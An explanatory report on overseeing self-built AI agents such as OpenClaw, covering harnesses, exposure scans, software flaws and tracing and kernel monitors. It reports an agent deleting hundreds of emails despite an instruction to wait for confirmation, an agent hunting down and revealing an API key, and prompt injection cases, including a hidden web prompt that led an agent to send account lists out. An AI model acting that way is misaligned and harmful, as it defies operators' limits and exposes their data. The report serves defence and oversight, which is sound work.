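# Monitoring and constraining AI agents built with open-source and low-code tools

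## What is a self-built AI agent, and who has a hand in it?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a customer database search or a payment command. Some agents are finished products that an AI laboratory operates on its own servers. Others are self-built, meaning that a person or organisation, the *builder*, assembles them from a model, a code library or visual editor, and ready-made connections to email, files and payment services. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. In a small business, the builder and the operator are often the same person.

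Building an agent takes little time or equipment. The makers of OpenClaw, a free agent program, tell newcomers that they need a supported version of one common piece of software, five minutes, and an API key, which is a password that identifies a customer's software to an online service. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* also lists a WhatsApp account, a machine that stays on, and some comfort with typed commands. No one has to approve the agent, and no single company oversees it. What anyone can observe or prevent depends on which parts the builder chose and whose machines they run on.

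### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, the program around the model that passes it information, runs the actions specified in its output and returns the results. LangChain, a company that publishes software for building agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

Take a small shop whose agent reads customer email, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to €100. A customer writes that a €38 lamp arrived broken. In the procedure that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for the company's Claude models, the run would go as follows:

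1. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's email and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name and purpose, and the information it needs.
2. The model answers with a *tool call*, a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and supplies the order number.
3. The harness searches the shop's records for that order.
4. The harness sends the model a new request, which contains the whole exchange so far and the search result.
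5. The model answers with a second tool call, for a refund of €38. The harness issues the refund and reports back in the same way. The model then writes a short note for the shop's owner, and because this answer contains no tool call, the loop ends.

According to Anthropic, "the model never runs anything on its own." Its request for a refund goes to ordinary software, which can check the amount, ask a person or discard the request before any refund is made. The shop can therefore set its €100 limit in the instructions, which the model may or may not follow, or in the harness with a line of code that rejects larger sums whatever the model requests.

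Under this procedure, Anthropic, the model's provider, receives the tool descriptions, the model's requests and the results, but never the code behind the tools. Each round resends the earlier exchange, so the customer's email reaches Anthropic three times in this short run.

Some tools run outside the builder's harness. Anthropic runs web search, page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and the builder's program usually receives information about these actions only after they have happened. The builder's main decision about such tools is whether to enable them.

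A run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools. It can also end because the model refuses to continue or the harness reaches a limit. LangChain's standard agent, for example, has a default limit of 9,999 steps, and the company advises builders to set a lower one for agents in real use.

### The ready-made parts

A *framework* is a reusable code library for building agents. In the LangChain framework, a builder names a model, lists some tools and writes instructions, and the *create_agent* function supplies the loop. The builder can also add checks for personal data, a cap on model calls, or a pause for a person to approve an action, but an agent works just as well without them in ordinary use. LangChain distinguishes frameworks from "runtimes", which keep long tasks running despite failures, and from harnesses, which are more complete and include built-in tools. Chase (2025), in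 *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, conceded that these categories overlap.

A *low-code platform* replaces most of the programming with blocks and connectors that the builder configures on screen. Workato, for example, is a hosted service for linking business software. According to its *Stripe Billing Operations* guide, the builder can connect Workato to Stripe, a payment company, either by pasting in a Stripe key or by signing in to Stripe and approving the connection. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* says that any person, agent or system holding an account's full secret key can do anything in that account, while a restricted key carries only the permissions its owner selects.

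A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to agents. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server declares what it supports, and an agent's software can request that declaration before doing anything else. A builder can therefore connect a new service without writing code for each action. Stripe runs such a server, and its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* guide lists refunds among the supported actions. PayPal also offers a refund tool. Issuing refunds is the most consequential thing the shop's agent can do, and that ability comes from an off-the-shelf tool.

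A *skill* is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. It is typically a folder with a text file that explains how to do a particular job and which tools to call. Stripe publishes skills for working with its service, and its plugin for agents installs them together with the connection to the tool server. Users of OpenClaw can install skills from a public registry, ClawHub.

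### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-known *self-hosted* agent, meaning one that runs on a machine the operator controls. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and by January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, the maker of Claude, complained about the trademark, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. In February he announced that he was moving to OpenAI, and a new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, took over stewardship of the project. OpenAI is a donor to the Foundation, which says its donors do not control the project.

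OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, runs continuously on a laptop or server and links chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack to a model the operator chooses. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Agent loop* documentation describes what happens when a message arrives. The program gathers the relevant instructions, skills and history, the model responds, and the program runs any tools the model requests. It then sends the reply and saves the session. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours. Operators can add code that blocks a tool call before it takes effect.

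The agent starts out in its own folder, but according to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, it can reach other files on the machine unless the operator switches on a *sandbox*. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Security researchers have criticised operators for granting agents broad access and, in some cases, leaving installations exposed to the internet.

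### Three arrangements

Self-built agents come in many combinations, but three arrangements cover most of what matters for oversight.

In the first, the agent runs on a hosted low-code platform. The shop's owner describes the task on screen and connects the shop's mailbox, order records and Stripe account. The platform runs the harness and calls a model, usually one it rents from another company. Every email, tool call and refund passes through the platform's servers.

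In the second arrangement the harness runs on the operator's own machine and sends its requests over the internet to a rented model. OpenClaw with a Claude or GPT model works this way. The session history stays with the operator, but the model provider receives whatever the harness sends.

The third arrangement is also self-hosted, but uses an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The shop runs both OpenClaw and the model on a computer in its back room. Prompts no longer leave the building, but emails still go through the mail service and refunds through Stripe.

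A builder can move from the second arrangement to the third by changing one short piece of text. In LangChain's sample code, the same command accepts either a Claude model from Anthropic or a model that runs through Ollama, a program for using downloaded models on one's own computer. Switching from Claude to a downloaded model means that a model provider is no longer involved. The sample code also shows an intermediate case, in which a hosting company such as Fireworks or Baseten runs GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The hosting company receives the prompts and can cut off access, so for oversight purposes the agent belongs to the second arrangement, even though its model is free to download.

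The table shows what each party can normally see and stop. "Host" means whoever supplies the machine the harness runs on. The EU AI Act sorts the same parties differently, into legal roles such as provider and deployer.

| Party | Hosted low-code platform | Self-hosted, rented model | Self-hosted, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Sees the text that the platform sends, often without knowing which customer it concerns. Can refuse requests or cut off the platform. | Sees instructions, emails, tool calls and results. Can refuse requests or close the account. | Sees nothing and can stop nothing once the operator has the model. |
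| **Framework maintainer** | Normally has no contact with the running agent. | Normally has no contact with the running agent. May receive a version check or usage statistics. Cannot stop it. | Same as with a rented model. |
| **Platform** | Sees the agent's configuration and its runs. Can block actions or suspend the agent. | Plays no part. | Plays no part. |
| **Builder** | Sees and can change the agent for as long as the builder has access to the account. | After handing the agent over, sees and stops only what the operator allows. | Same as with a rented model. |
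| **Operator** | Sees the records that the platform displays. Can switch off the agent and withdraw its access to other services. | Sees all records on the machine. Can change the harness, stop the program and withdraw access. | Same as with a rented model, and also controls the model itself. |
| **Host** | Is the platform, or a cloud company that supplies it. The cloud company can shut down servers but has little view of a single agent. | On a rented server, sees network connections and can shut down the machine. On the operator's own computer, there is no separate host. | Same as with a rented model. |
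| **Outside service** (mail, payments) | Sees the requests that reach it, but not the reasoning behind them. Can refuse them or revoke access. | Same as on a platform. | Same as on a platform. |

The framework maintainer's row may show less control over installed software than readers expect. OpenClaw is a clear case. By default, each installation sends the Foundation one request a day to check for a newer version. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the request includes the program's version and basic facts about the computer, but no messages, prompts, model names or anything that identifies the installation. Operators can turn the check off. The OpenClaw service that receives the request keeps an approximate location, down to the city, for three months, and its reply can include a short note to operators. If the Foundation learned that someone's agent was paying out fraudulent refunds,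 it could not use these records to find the agent, and it has no switch to stop it. It could publish a corrected version and a warning, then wait for operators to install the update and read the warning.

Other maintainers learn somewhat more. CrewAI's *Telemetry* page states that the company, which publishes a framework of the same name, collects tool names and agent roles by default. From a tool named "issue_refund" it could infer that some agent handles refunds. It receives prompts and responses only if the user opts in to sharing more, and users can turn off collection entirely. LangChain sells a separate service, LangSmith, that stores *traces*, the time-ordered records of an agent's model calls, tool calls and results. LangChain's framework works without LangSmith, but builders who send traces there give the company a detailed view of their agents. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*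 page, ClawHub records which skills and versions logged-in users install, but nothing about what agents do with them.

Maintainers influence an agent before it runs, through the defaults they choose. For example, LangChain's limit of 9,999 steps applies to every builder who doesn't change it.

### What stays the same for the shop

The shop's two versions of the agent, one on a hosted platform and one running an open-weight model in the back room, differ in almost every row of the table. The exception is the row for outside services, since either version needs Stripe to carry out a refund.

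Stripe has used this position to log the calls that agents make to its tool server and to let account administrators revoke an agent's access. When an agent acts with a user's own login, Stripe can require that user to approve a refund on its website. Agents that work unattended use a special key with an "agent" tag, and for these keys Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists refunds among the actions that need a person's approval by default. The account holder can change or delete this rule, and the shop would have to do so for small refunds to go out without a person's approval. The €100 limit would then depend on whatever the shop puts in the rule's place.

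The protection also depends on Stripe knowing that it is dealing with an agent. Stripe gave users of its tool server until 30 November 2026 to replace full-access keys and untagged restricted keys. But a harness can instead call Stripe's ordinary programming interface with an ordinary key, as shop software has long done. Neither the deadline nor the default rules for agent-tagged keys apply in that case.

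## How are these agents set up in practice, and what weaknesses follow?

Nobody keeps a register of self-built agents. The closest substitute is the counts made by security companies, which scan the internet for programs that respond to outside connections. Several of these companies have been counting OpenClaw installations since January 2026.

### What an internet scan counts

A machine with a public internet address accepts connections at numbered ports. A scanning program tries a chosen port at every address and examines the response. OpenClaw's control panel is a web page where the operator talks to the agent, reads its history and changes its settings. It uses port 18789 unless the operator picks another. If the scanner receives the panel's page, it records the installation as *exposed*.

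An "exposed" panel is one that anyone on the internet can reach, though not necessarily get into. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, most of the panels the company found in January still required a token, which works like a password.

TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know* cites the security company Bitsight's counts of 679 exposed installations on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February. The second figure is a running total, so the 47-fold difference doesn't measure growth in the number exposed at one time. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that Bitsight scanned port 18789 across the internet once a day and counted every distinct installation it saw on any of those days, including those later removed. Growth was still very fast. Bitsight's detections rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January alone, and Censys saw an increase from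 about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week.

A running total collected over weeks or months is a poor guide to how many installations are online at once. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned daily for a year for exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. They recorded 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the final day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and a tenth appeared on at least 90 days. Ollama serves models and is not itself an agent, and a machine whose address changes is counted again, so the ratio doesn't carry over to OpenClaw.

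### Later counts, and why they differ

Scanners also recognise OpenClaw in different ways. SecurityScorecard, another security company, searched first for the title of the panel's page and then for its icon. The icon search found two-thirds more installations, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, although new ones were also appearing in the meantime. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported a much higher count from the same company. Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reported that a search on Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, found far fewer.

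For the spring, the blog CyberDesserts (2026) reports its own query of Censys's data in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a much larger estimate from other reports. Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) and Sabin's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026) give Censys's own later counts.

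| Date in 2026 | Who scanned | What they looked for | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Replies on the default port | 31,674 (running total) |
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Page title | 24,034 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Page icon | 40,214 |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Characteristic replies | More than 135,000 |
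| By 12 February | Shodan search | Identifying text in replies | 4,765 |
| Late March | Unnamed "live checks" in *ASTELD* | Not stated | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | Characteristic replies on four ports | 63,070 |
| 7 April | Censys | Control panels | 85,478 |
| July | Censys | Control panels | More than 54,000 |

The half-million figure deserves little weight. It is eight times what Censys's data showed in the same weeks, and it comes without a method.

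CyberDesserts concluded that exposure fell by 53% between February and the end of March, but it compared SecurityScorecard's figure of 135,000 with one from Censys. Censys's own counts rose from January to April and were lower in July. Even within that series, the increase of 22,000 between 31 March and 7 April may have come more from a different query than from new installations.

These scans all miss agents that can't be reached from outside. Many operators reportedly connect to OpenClaw through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that avoids opening a port, and Censys knew of no public figure for how many do so. A LangChain script that runs each night to sort invoices has no control panel for a scan to find. Closing a port also doesn't make an agent safer in other respects. CyberDesserts points out that the installation disappears from the count, but the agent keeps all its permissions.

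Scans also rarely identify the operator. Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* classifies 94% of observations as "Technology", largely because cloud companies own the addresses their customers use. About half of the 63,070 installations in the March query were hosted by three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A scan that cannot identify the customer can therefore often still identify the hosting company, which can contact the customer.

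### Why operators open the panel

OpenClaw's design assumes that the panel and its user are on the same machine. Censys states that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, but Techzine reported that SecurityScorecard found it listening on every network. The disagreement matters less if, as Cruz describes, the installer asks the operator to choose. People want to reach their assistant from a phone, many rent a cheap server to run it on, and opening the panel to every network takes less effort than setting up a private network.

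An operator who does this gets an error message, since OpenClaw treats only local connections as secure. Cruz found two common ways around it. Some operators put OpenClaw behind a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives outside connections and forwards them. Because the proxy runs on the same machine, OpenClaw treated every visitor as a local user and could let them in without a password. According to Mynavi News, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained model keys, chat-service credentials and conversation histories from unprotected panels, and advised operators who use a proxy to set a password or tell OpenClaw which proxies to trust. Other operators turned off the check in OpenClaw's settings. OpenClaw still required a password or token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

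Anyone who gets into the panel can use everything the agent can use. Bitsight tested this on its own installation by asking the agent for the company's Anthropic key. The agent first produced a configuration file that didn't contain the key. When Bitsight asked again, the agent searched the machine until it found the key, then displayed it.

Strangers do look for such panels. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and received the first probes within minutes. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing that port, though other software uses it too. The monitoring company GreyNoise classed 3,282 of those addresses as malicious. It is much less clear how often the probes succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that SecurityScorecard had linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity. But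 rented servers' addresses pass from one customer to the next, so some of that activity may date from a previous customer.

### How many builders use controls

Good figures on logging, access rules and written policies are scarce. TechTarget, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that roughly 58% of organisations monitor their AI agents and 37% can stop one when something goes wrong. TechTarget doesn't give the sample size, method or question wording, so "monitoring" could mean anything from tracing every tool call to checking the bill once a month.

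Security vendors often sponsor surveys on this subject, and those surveys deserve less weight because the sponsor sells the controls they ask about, helps choose the questions, and benefits when the results show most companies falling short. Respondents also tend to be security managers, who may not know about an agent a colleague recently installed and can't speak for a shop owner who runs OpenClaw.

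Scanning companies also have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, since they sell services that find exposed systems, but others can check their work. Censys published the query behind its January count, so anyone with access to its search engine can rerun it.

Scans give some direct evidence about controls. n8n is a low-code platform that organisations can run on their own servers to connect AI models with services such as Slack and Google Drive. Hinton (2026) reports in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* that 67% of the exposed n8n servers Censys found in July had no protective proxy between the program and the internet. The sample excludes servers behind company firewalls, so the figure describes the less careful operators. Scans also can't show whether an operator keeps traces, caps refunds or asks a person to approve them.

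*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) uses a standard catalogue of software weaknesses to classify the problems users reported in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Of the 521 weaknesses, 35.3% concerned access, such as overly broad permissions, 18.4% concerned exposure, and 16.7% concerned injection, in which hostile input changes what a program does. The sample covers only what people noticed and chose to report. It will tend to understate weak monitoring, because an operator without logs is unlikely to post about the lack of them.

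Larger organisations have had trouble with monitoring too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), an account by specialists who test systems by attacking them, describes a gap in the tools that help teams understand why an agent misbehaved. Several companies and academic groups were working on such tools during the tests.

### Flaws in the software

An operator who keeps the panel private and chooses a strong password is still exposed to flaws in the code behind it. OpenClaw's best-documented flaw is CVE-2026-25253, which scores 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. An operator who clicked a malicious link could lose control of the agent to an attacker. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes how the attacker could then escape the sandbox and run commands on the machine. The flaw also affected installations that accepted only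 local connections, according to Techzine, so no scan can count the people at risk.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 29 January, three days before the date of MITRE's entry. In SecurityScorecard's February scan, most exposed installations still ran older versions, and 12,812 of them were open to a full takeover through at least one flaw.

Many more flaws followed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, 73 of them from one coordinated audit. The number is high partly because many researchers were looking, and a less popular agent may have a clean record only because fewer people have examined it. The location of the flaws is more informative than their number. One of the two largest groups concerns the connection to OpenClaw's Gateway, and an attacker who controls the Gateway can reach every component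 that communicates through it.

Censys found 113,926 exposed n8n servers in July, more than twice its figure for OpenClaw. It could read the version number on 89% of them, and about 77,000 ran a release with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher. The version number alone doesn't prove that an attacker could get in. Some of the flaws also need particular settings to work, but excluding them barely changes the count. A break-in would be serious because n8n stores the credentials for every service it connects.

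The median n8n server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the latest version. n8n's developers were therefore publishing nearly one release a day, and researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in about nine months. Few small businesses will keep up with these updates by hand.

Langflow, a visual builder for AI workflows, has fewer recorded flaws but clearer evidence of attacks. In a preview of its annual report, Censys (2026) listed 18 flaws since 2024. Four are on the US cybersecurity agency's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and several let an outsider run code without logging in. Langflow's exposure nevertheless grew by 169% in nine months. The preview also covers LiteLLM, a program that routes an organisation's requests to several model providers. Builders can use such a program as a control point, but attackers have exploited a flaw in LiteLLM too. One break-in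 exposes the keys for every provider behind it.

In a preview of its report, Censys counted about 294,000 addresses with exposed AI software in July, up from 183,000 the previous October. The final report lowered those counts to 267,915 and 164,088. Growth was a little over 60% in both versions, so the trend is more reliable than either total.

A fix only helps the operators who install it. For five flaws in Ollama, Xu and colleagues found that between 0.43% and 2.90% of vulnerable addresses were upgraded in place during the year. The population became safer mainly because old installations disappeared and newer ones replaced them. Operators can upgrade faster when they see a reason to. Among users of Cleo, a file-transfer product that Censys also tracked, a median of 1.9% normally upgraded each month. After a critical flaw was disclosed, the rate rose to 38.4%, and by January 2025, with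 attacks under way, 63% had upgraded. Customers of a hosted platform rarely need to install fixes themselves, because the platform company can do it for all of them at once.

### Four kinds of failure

Incidents with self-built agents have four main causes: careless setup, a flawed or malicious component, the agent's own misjudgement, and an operator who intends harm. A measure that works against one cause may do nothing about the others.

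Careless setup can expose an agent even when the software works as its makers intended. The security company Intruder found n8n and Flowise, another low-code builder, running on the open internet without a login, in some cases on servers whose owners clearly believed they were internal. One Flowise installation revealed the entire business logic of a company's chatbot. Safer defaults help with this problem, but patches can't, because the software has no flaw to repair. Intruder's account in The Hacker News (2026), based on a survey of about a million exposed services, describes a pattern of AI projects that ship with no authentication by default. Ollama, for example, has no built-in authentication. Its ordinary installation accepts only local connections, but its official package for Docker, a common way to run software on servers, accepts connections from any network.

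Changing a default affects only new installations of the new version. The first release under the OpenClaw name removed the option of running without a login, but Cruz saw the number of exposed installations of Moltbot, the previous version, keep rising after the change. Bitsight couldn't establish why. Someone has to contact the people already running old software, and Xu and colleagues suggest that cloud companies do it. The five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belong to cloud or hosting companies, so a few firms could warn a large share of the operators.

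A flawed or malicious component can harm an operator who set everything up correctly. The remedy for a flaw is to update quickly, but updating may be the wrong response to a malicious component because its publisher also controls the updates, so the useful check comes before installation. In January, attackers published n8n add-ons that posed as legitimate integrations, and at least eight of them collected credentials while workflows ran. The following month, researchers found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub. In both cases the damage depended on what the component could reach, so there is reason to give the shop's agent a restricted Stripe key even if every part of it looks trustworthy.

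An agent can make a harmful mistake even when access to it is secured and its code has no defects. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's AI laboratory, reported that an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails despite an instruction to wait for confirmation. An outsider can also cause such a mistake through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. According to TechTarget's summary, the programmer Simon Willison considers an agent most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. The shop's agent meets all three conditions, because it looks up orders, reads customers' emails and can answer them.

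A strong password would not protect the shop if a customer emailed the agent instructions to send someone else's order history. As with the €100 refund limit, a rule in the harness is the more dependable remedy. This rule would let the agent look up only orders linked to the sender's email address. It would make the agent somewhat less useful, since a customer who writes from a new address would have to wait for a person.

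Operators control most of the safeguards on their agents, so these offer little protection against an operator who intends harm. The DFIR Report (2026), a publication by investigators of computer intrusions, describes an operation called Bissa scanner, which broke into systems at scale and collected passwords and keys. Its operator used an AI-enabled workflow to collect and sort the stolen data faster, and had built repeatable procedures for checking which credentials worked. Spending caps, approval steps and careful logs would not have stopped the operator, who could have switched them off. Only a party that the operator doesn't control can intervene, such as a model provider that closes the account or a hosting company that shuts down the server.

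A hijacked agent can look the same from outside as one whose owner intends harm, since both may use stolen credentials and send unwanted messages. But the hijacked agent's owner is also a victim, and has good reason to revoke its keys once someone gets in touch.

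## What can be recorded of an agent's behaviour, and from where?

An owner who learns that someone has hijacked their agent will want to know which emails it read, whose orders it looked up and how much money it paid out. They can find out only if a program recorded this at the time. The harness usually does this, and it can produce a trace of every run. A gateway or the computer's operating system can also record what an agent does, and each of the three captures some things that the others miss.

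### How a trace is made

A trace consists of *spans*, each a record of one operation with a name, start time, end time and labelled fields. The harness opens a span when it sends a request to the model and closes it when the answer arrives, and it does the same for each tool call. Every span includes the IDs of its trace and the span above it, so a viewer can display model calls and tool calls nested under the run that caused them.

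One monitoring program can read traces from many agents only if the labels are consistent. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for recording what software does, set up a group for generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the group first covered single model calls and later added agents, tool servers and scores for answer quality.

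For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires recording the type of operation and, if the call fails, the type of error. It recommends recording the tool's name and description and an identifier for the call. The arguments and result are optional, and both carry a warning that they may contain sensitive information. For the whole run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model, and the number of tokens. Tokens here are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text, not the password-like tokens that protect OpenClaw's control panel.

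These conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means field names can change. An earlier version had already renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. An alert that searches for the old name finds nothing in the new records, so its owner may assume that nothing is wrong. To avoid sudden breaks, OpenTelemetry tells existing recording software to keep its old format until the user opts in to the new one, so two agents in the same company can use different labels for the same thing.

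They can also use the same label for different things. As Holloran explains, OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text that the provider has kept from an earlier request and bills at a discount, while Anthropic counts such text separately. Suppose a request to Claude contains 2,260 tokens, of which 2,140 were kept from an earlier request. Anthropic's main figure is then 120. OpenTelemetry's convention calls for the full 2,260, so a program that copies Anthropic's figure will make the call look much cheaper than it was.

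Someone also has to write the code that produces the spans. That code already exists for OpenAI's Python library, and a builder can switch it on with one line. Other software takes more work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that covering each new framework takes "substantial engineering time", and the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the job under engineers' review. Builders who write their own tools may have to add the spans by hand. Model providers can also supply part of the record. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public trial of a feature that sends traces of a customer's Claude use to the customer's existing monitoring tools.

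### The shop's trace

The invented trace below covers the run in which the shop's agent refunds a customer €38 for a broken lamp. It contains only fields that OpenTelemetry's conventions allow by default. Arrows mark spans that belong to the run in the top row.

| Start | Length | Span | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 8.5 s | invoke_agent refund-agent | Agent version 1.3, conversation 5127 |
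| 0.1 s | 2.1 s | ↳ chat | Claude model, 1,850 tokens in, 60 out, stopped to call a tool |
| 2.3 s | 0.3 s | ↳ execute_tool look_up_order | Call 1, no error |
| 2.7 s | 2.4 s | ↳ chat | Claude model, 2,140 tokens in, 70 out, stopped to call a tool |
| 5.2 s | 1.1 s | ↳ execute_tool issue_refund | Call 2, no error |
| 6.4 s | 2.0 s | ↳ chat | Claude model, 2,260 tokens in, 90 out, finished |

The shop's owner can tell from these six rows that the agent looked up an order before it issued a refund, that neither tool call failed, and which version of the agent was running. The owner can also work out the cost of the run from the token counts, which rise from call to call because each call resends the exchange so far. If customers complain about slow answers, the owner can check whether the model or the order database is causing the delay.

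The trace doesn't contain the refund amount. If the agent had paid out €380 instead of €38, all six rows could look the same. To see the amount, the owner would have to turn on content recording, which adds the customer's email, the model's answers, and the arguments and result of each tool call.

A trace with full content can show that Stripe accepted the refund, but not that the lamp was broken. It also contains whatever explanation the model wrote for its decision, which may not be the real cause. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points to a gap in the standard fields, which identify the software that ran so that a developer can repair it. An auditor would also want to know who authorised the agent to issue refunds, within what limits, and whether the agent stayed within them.

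A builder can fill part of that gap with extra fields, such as the refund limit in force and the name of the person who set it. Some harnesses are designed to keep this kind of record. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes one that separates the actions a model proposes from those the harness authorises, and records decisions as well as outcomes. After a failure, the operator should then be able to find the tool call or decision that caused it. The paper presents a design but no measurements, so we don't yet know how well this works in a real investigation.

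### Recording from outside the harness

A harness can record the prompt, the tool, the arguments and the conversation together, which makes its traces the easiest to interpret. But it records only the operations it handles itself. If a tool call runs a script, the trace may contain a single successful span, whatever the script did. An attacker who takes over the harness also controls what it records.

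A gateway is a separate program that relays an agent's requests to a model or a tool server. OpenClaw calls its own central process the Gateway, but that process is part of the harness. A gateway for model traffic, such as LiteLLM, receives the prompts and the model's answers, including any tool calls the model requests, but an operator can't confirm from this traffic that the harness carried out those calls. A gateway for tool traffic receives the tool calls with their arguments and results, but usually not the conversation that led to them.

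Gateways are most useful to an organisation with many agents. If twenty employees have each built an agent with a different framework, one gateway can record all the agents' tool calls in the same format, and none of the employees can edit its log. The gateway does not record anything an agent does by another route, so a company that relies on a gateway also needs a way to ensure that its agents use it.

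The operating system is a third place from which to record an agent's behaviour. Programs go through its core, the *kernel*, whenever they open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A monitor in the kernel can record these events whichever framework the agent uses, even when a script started by the agent causes them. However, it doesn't record why they happened. For example, a record might contain only a program's number and the name of the file it opened, without showing whether a customer's request or a hidden instruction led to it.

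*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines the two kinds of record. Messages between an agent and its model provider are encrypted while they travel over the internet, but the agent's own machine encrypts and decrypts them, and the tool copies the readable text at that point. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets administrators attach small monitoring programs to the kernel and to other software, so the agent itself needs no changes.

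AgentSight then matches the model's responses with system events. It uses three clues:

- **Family:** the event comes from the agent's program or from another program that the agent started.
- **Timing:** the event follows shortly after a response from the model.
- **Content:** the event involves a file name, web address or command that also appears in the response.

For example, if the model's response contains a command to delete *old-orders.csv*, and a program started by the agent deletes a file of that name a moment later, all three clues link the deletion to the response. An investigator can then trace the response back to the email that prompted it. A second language model then assesses whether the events in the combined record fit the agent's task.

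In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to build software whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Another test involved an agent stuck in a loop, and a third involved six agents that interfered with each other. The researchers chose the cases for these three demonstrations, which don't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

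AgentSight's clues work best when effects follow quickly. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that it can lose track of effects that appear much later. Their tool attaches a lasting label to the files and connections an agent touches, linking them to the exchange with the model that started the chain of events. It traced both delayed attacks that the researchers staged. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would have failed to trace these attacks, but they didn't run the two tools side by side on them. They also haven't measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss related ones.

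Neither tool slows an agent down much. Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight added an average delay of 2.9% over three coding tasks, and Bao and colleagues' figures for similar tasks give the same average. AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8.0%. Access is the greater obstacle, because installing such a monitor requires administrator rights on the machine. The shop could install one on the computer in its back room, but if its agent runs on a hosted low-code platform, only the platform or its cloud company could do so.

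### How much each position covers

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared these positions. They listed 15 kinds of path by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and eight placements for a control, ranging from no control to one in the kernel. For each combination, they worked out whether an action on that path would pass through the control. They studied controls that can allow or refuse actions, but the result also matters for monitoring, because a control can't log an action that never reaches it.

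The table gives the results for four of the eight placements. It leaves out paths where the answer depends on how the operator configures the system.

| Placement | Kinds of path checked by design, out of 15 | Information available to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway in front of tool servers | 1 | Full content of each tool call |
| Gateway that all tool servers must use | 3 | Full content of each tool call |
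| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of programs, but no tool name or session |

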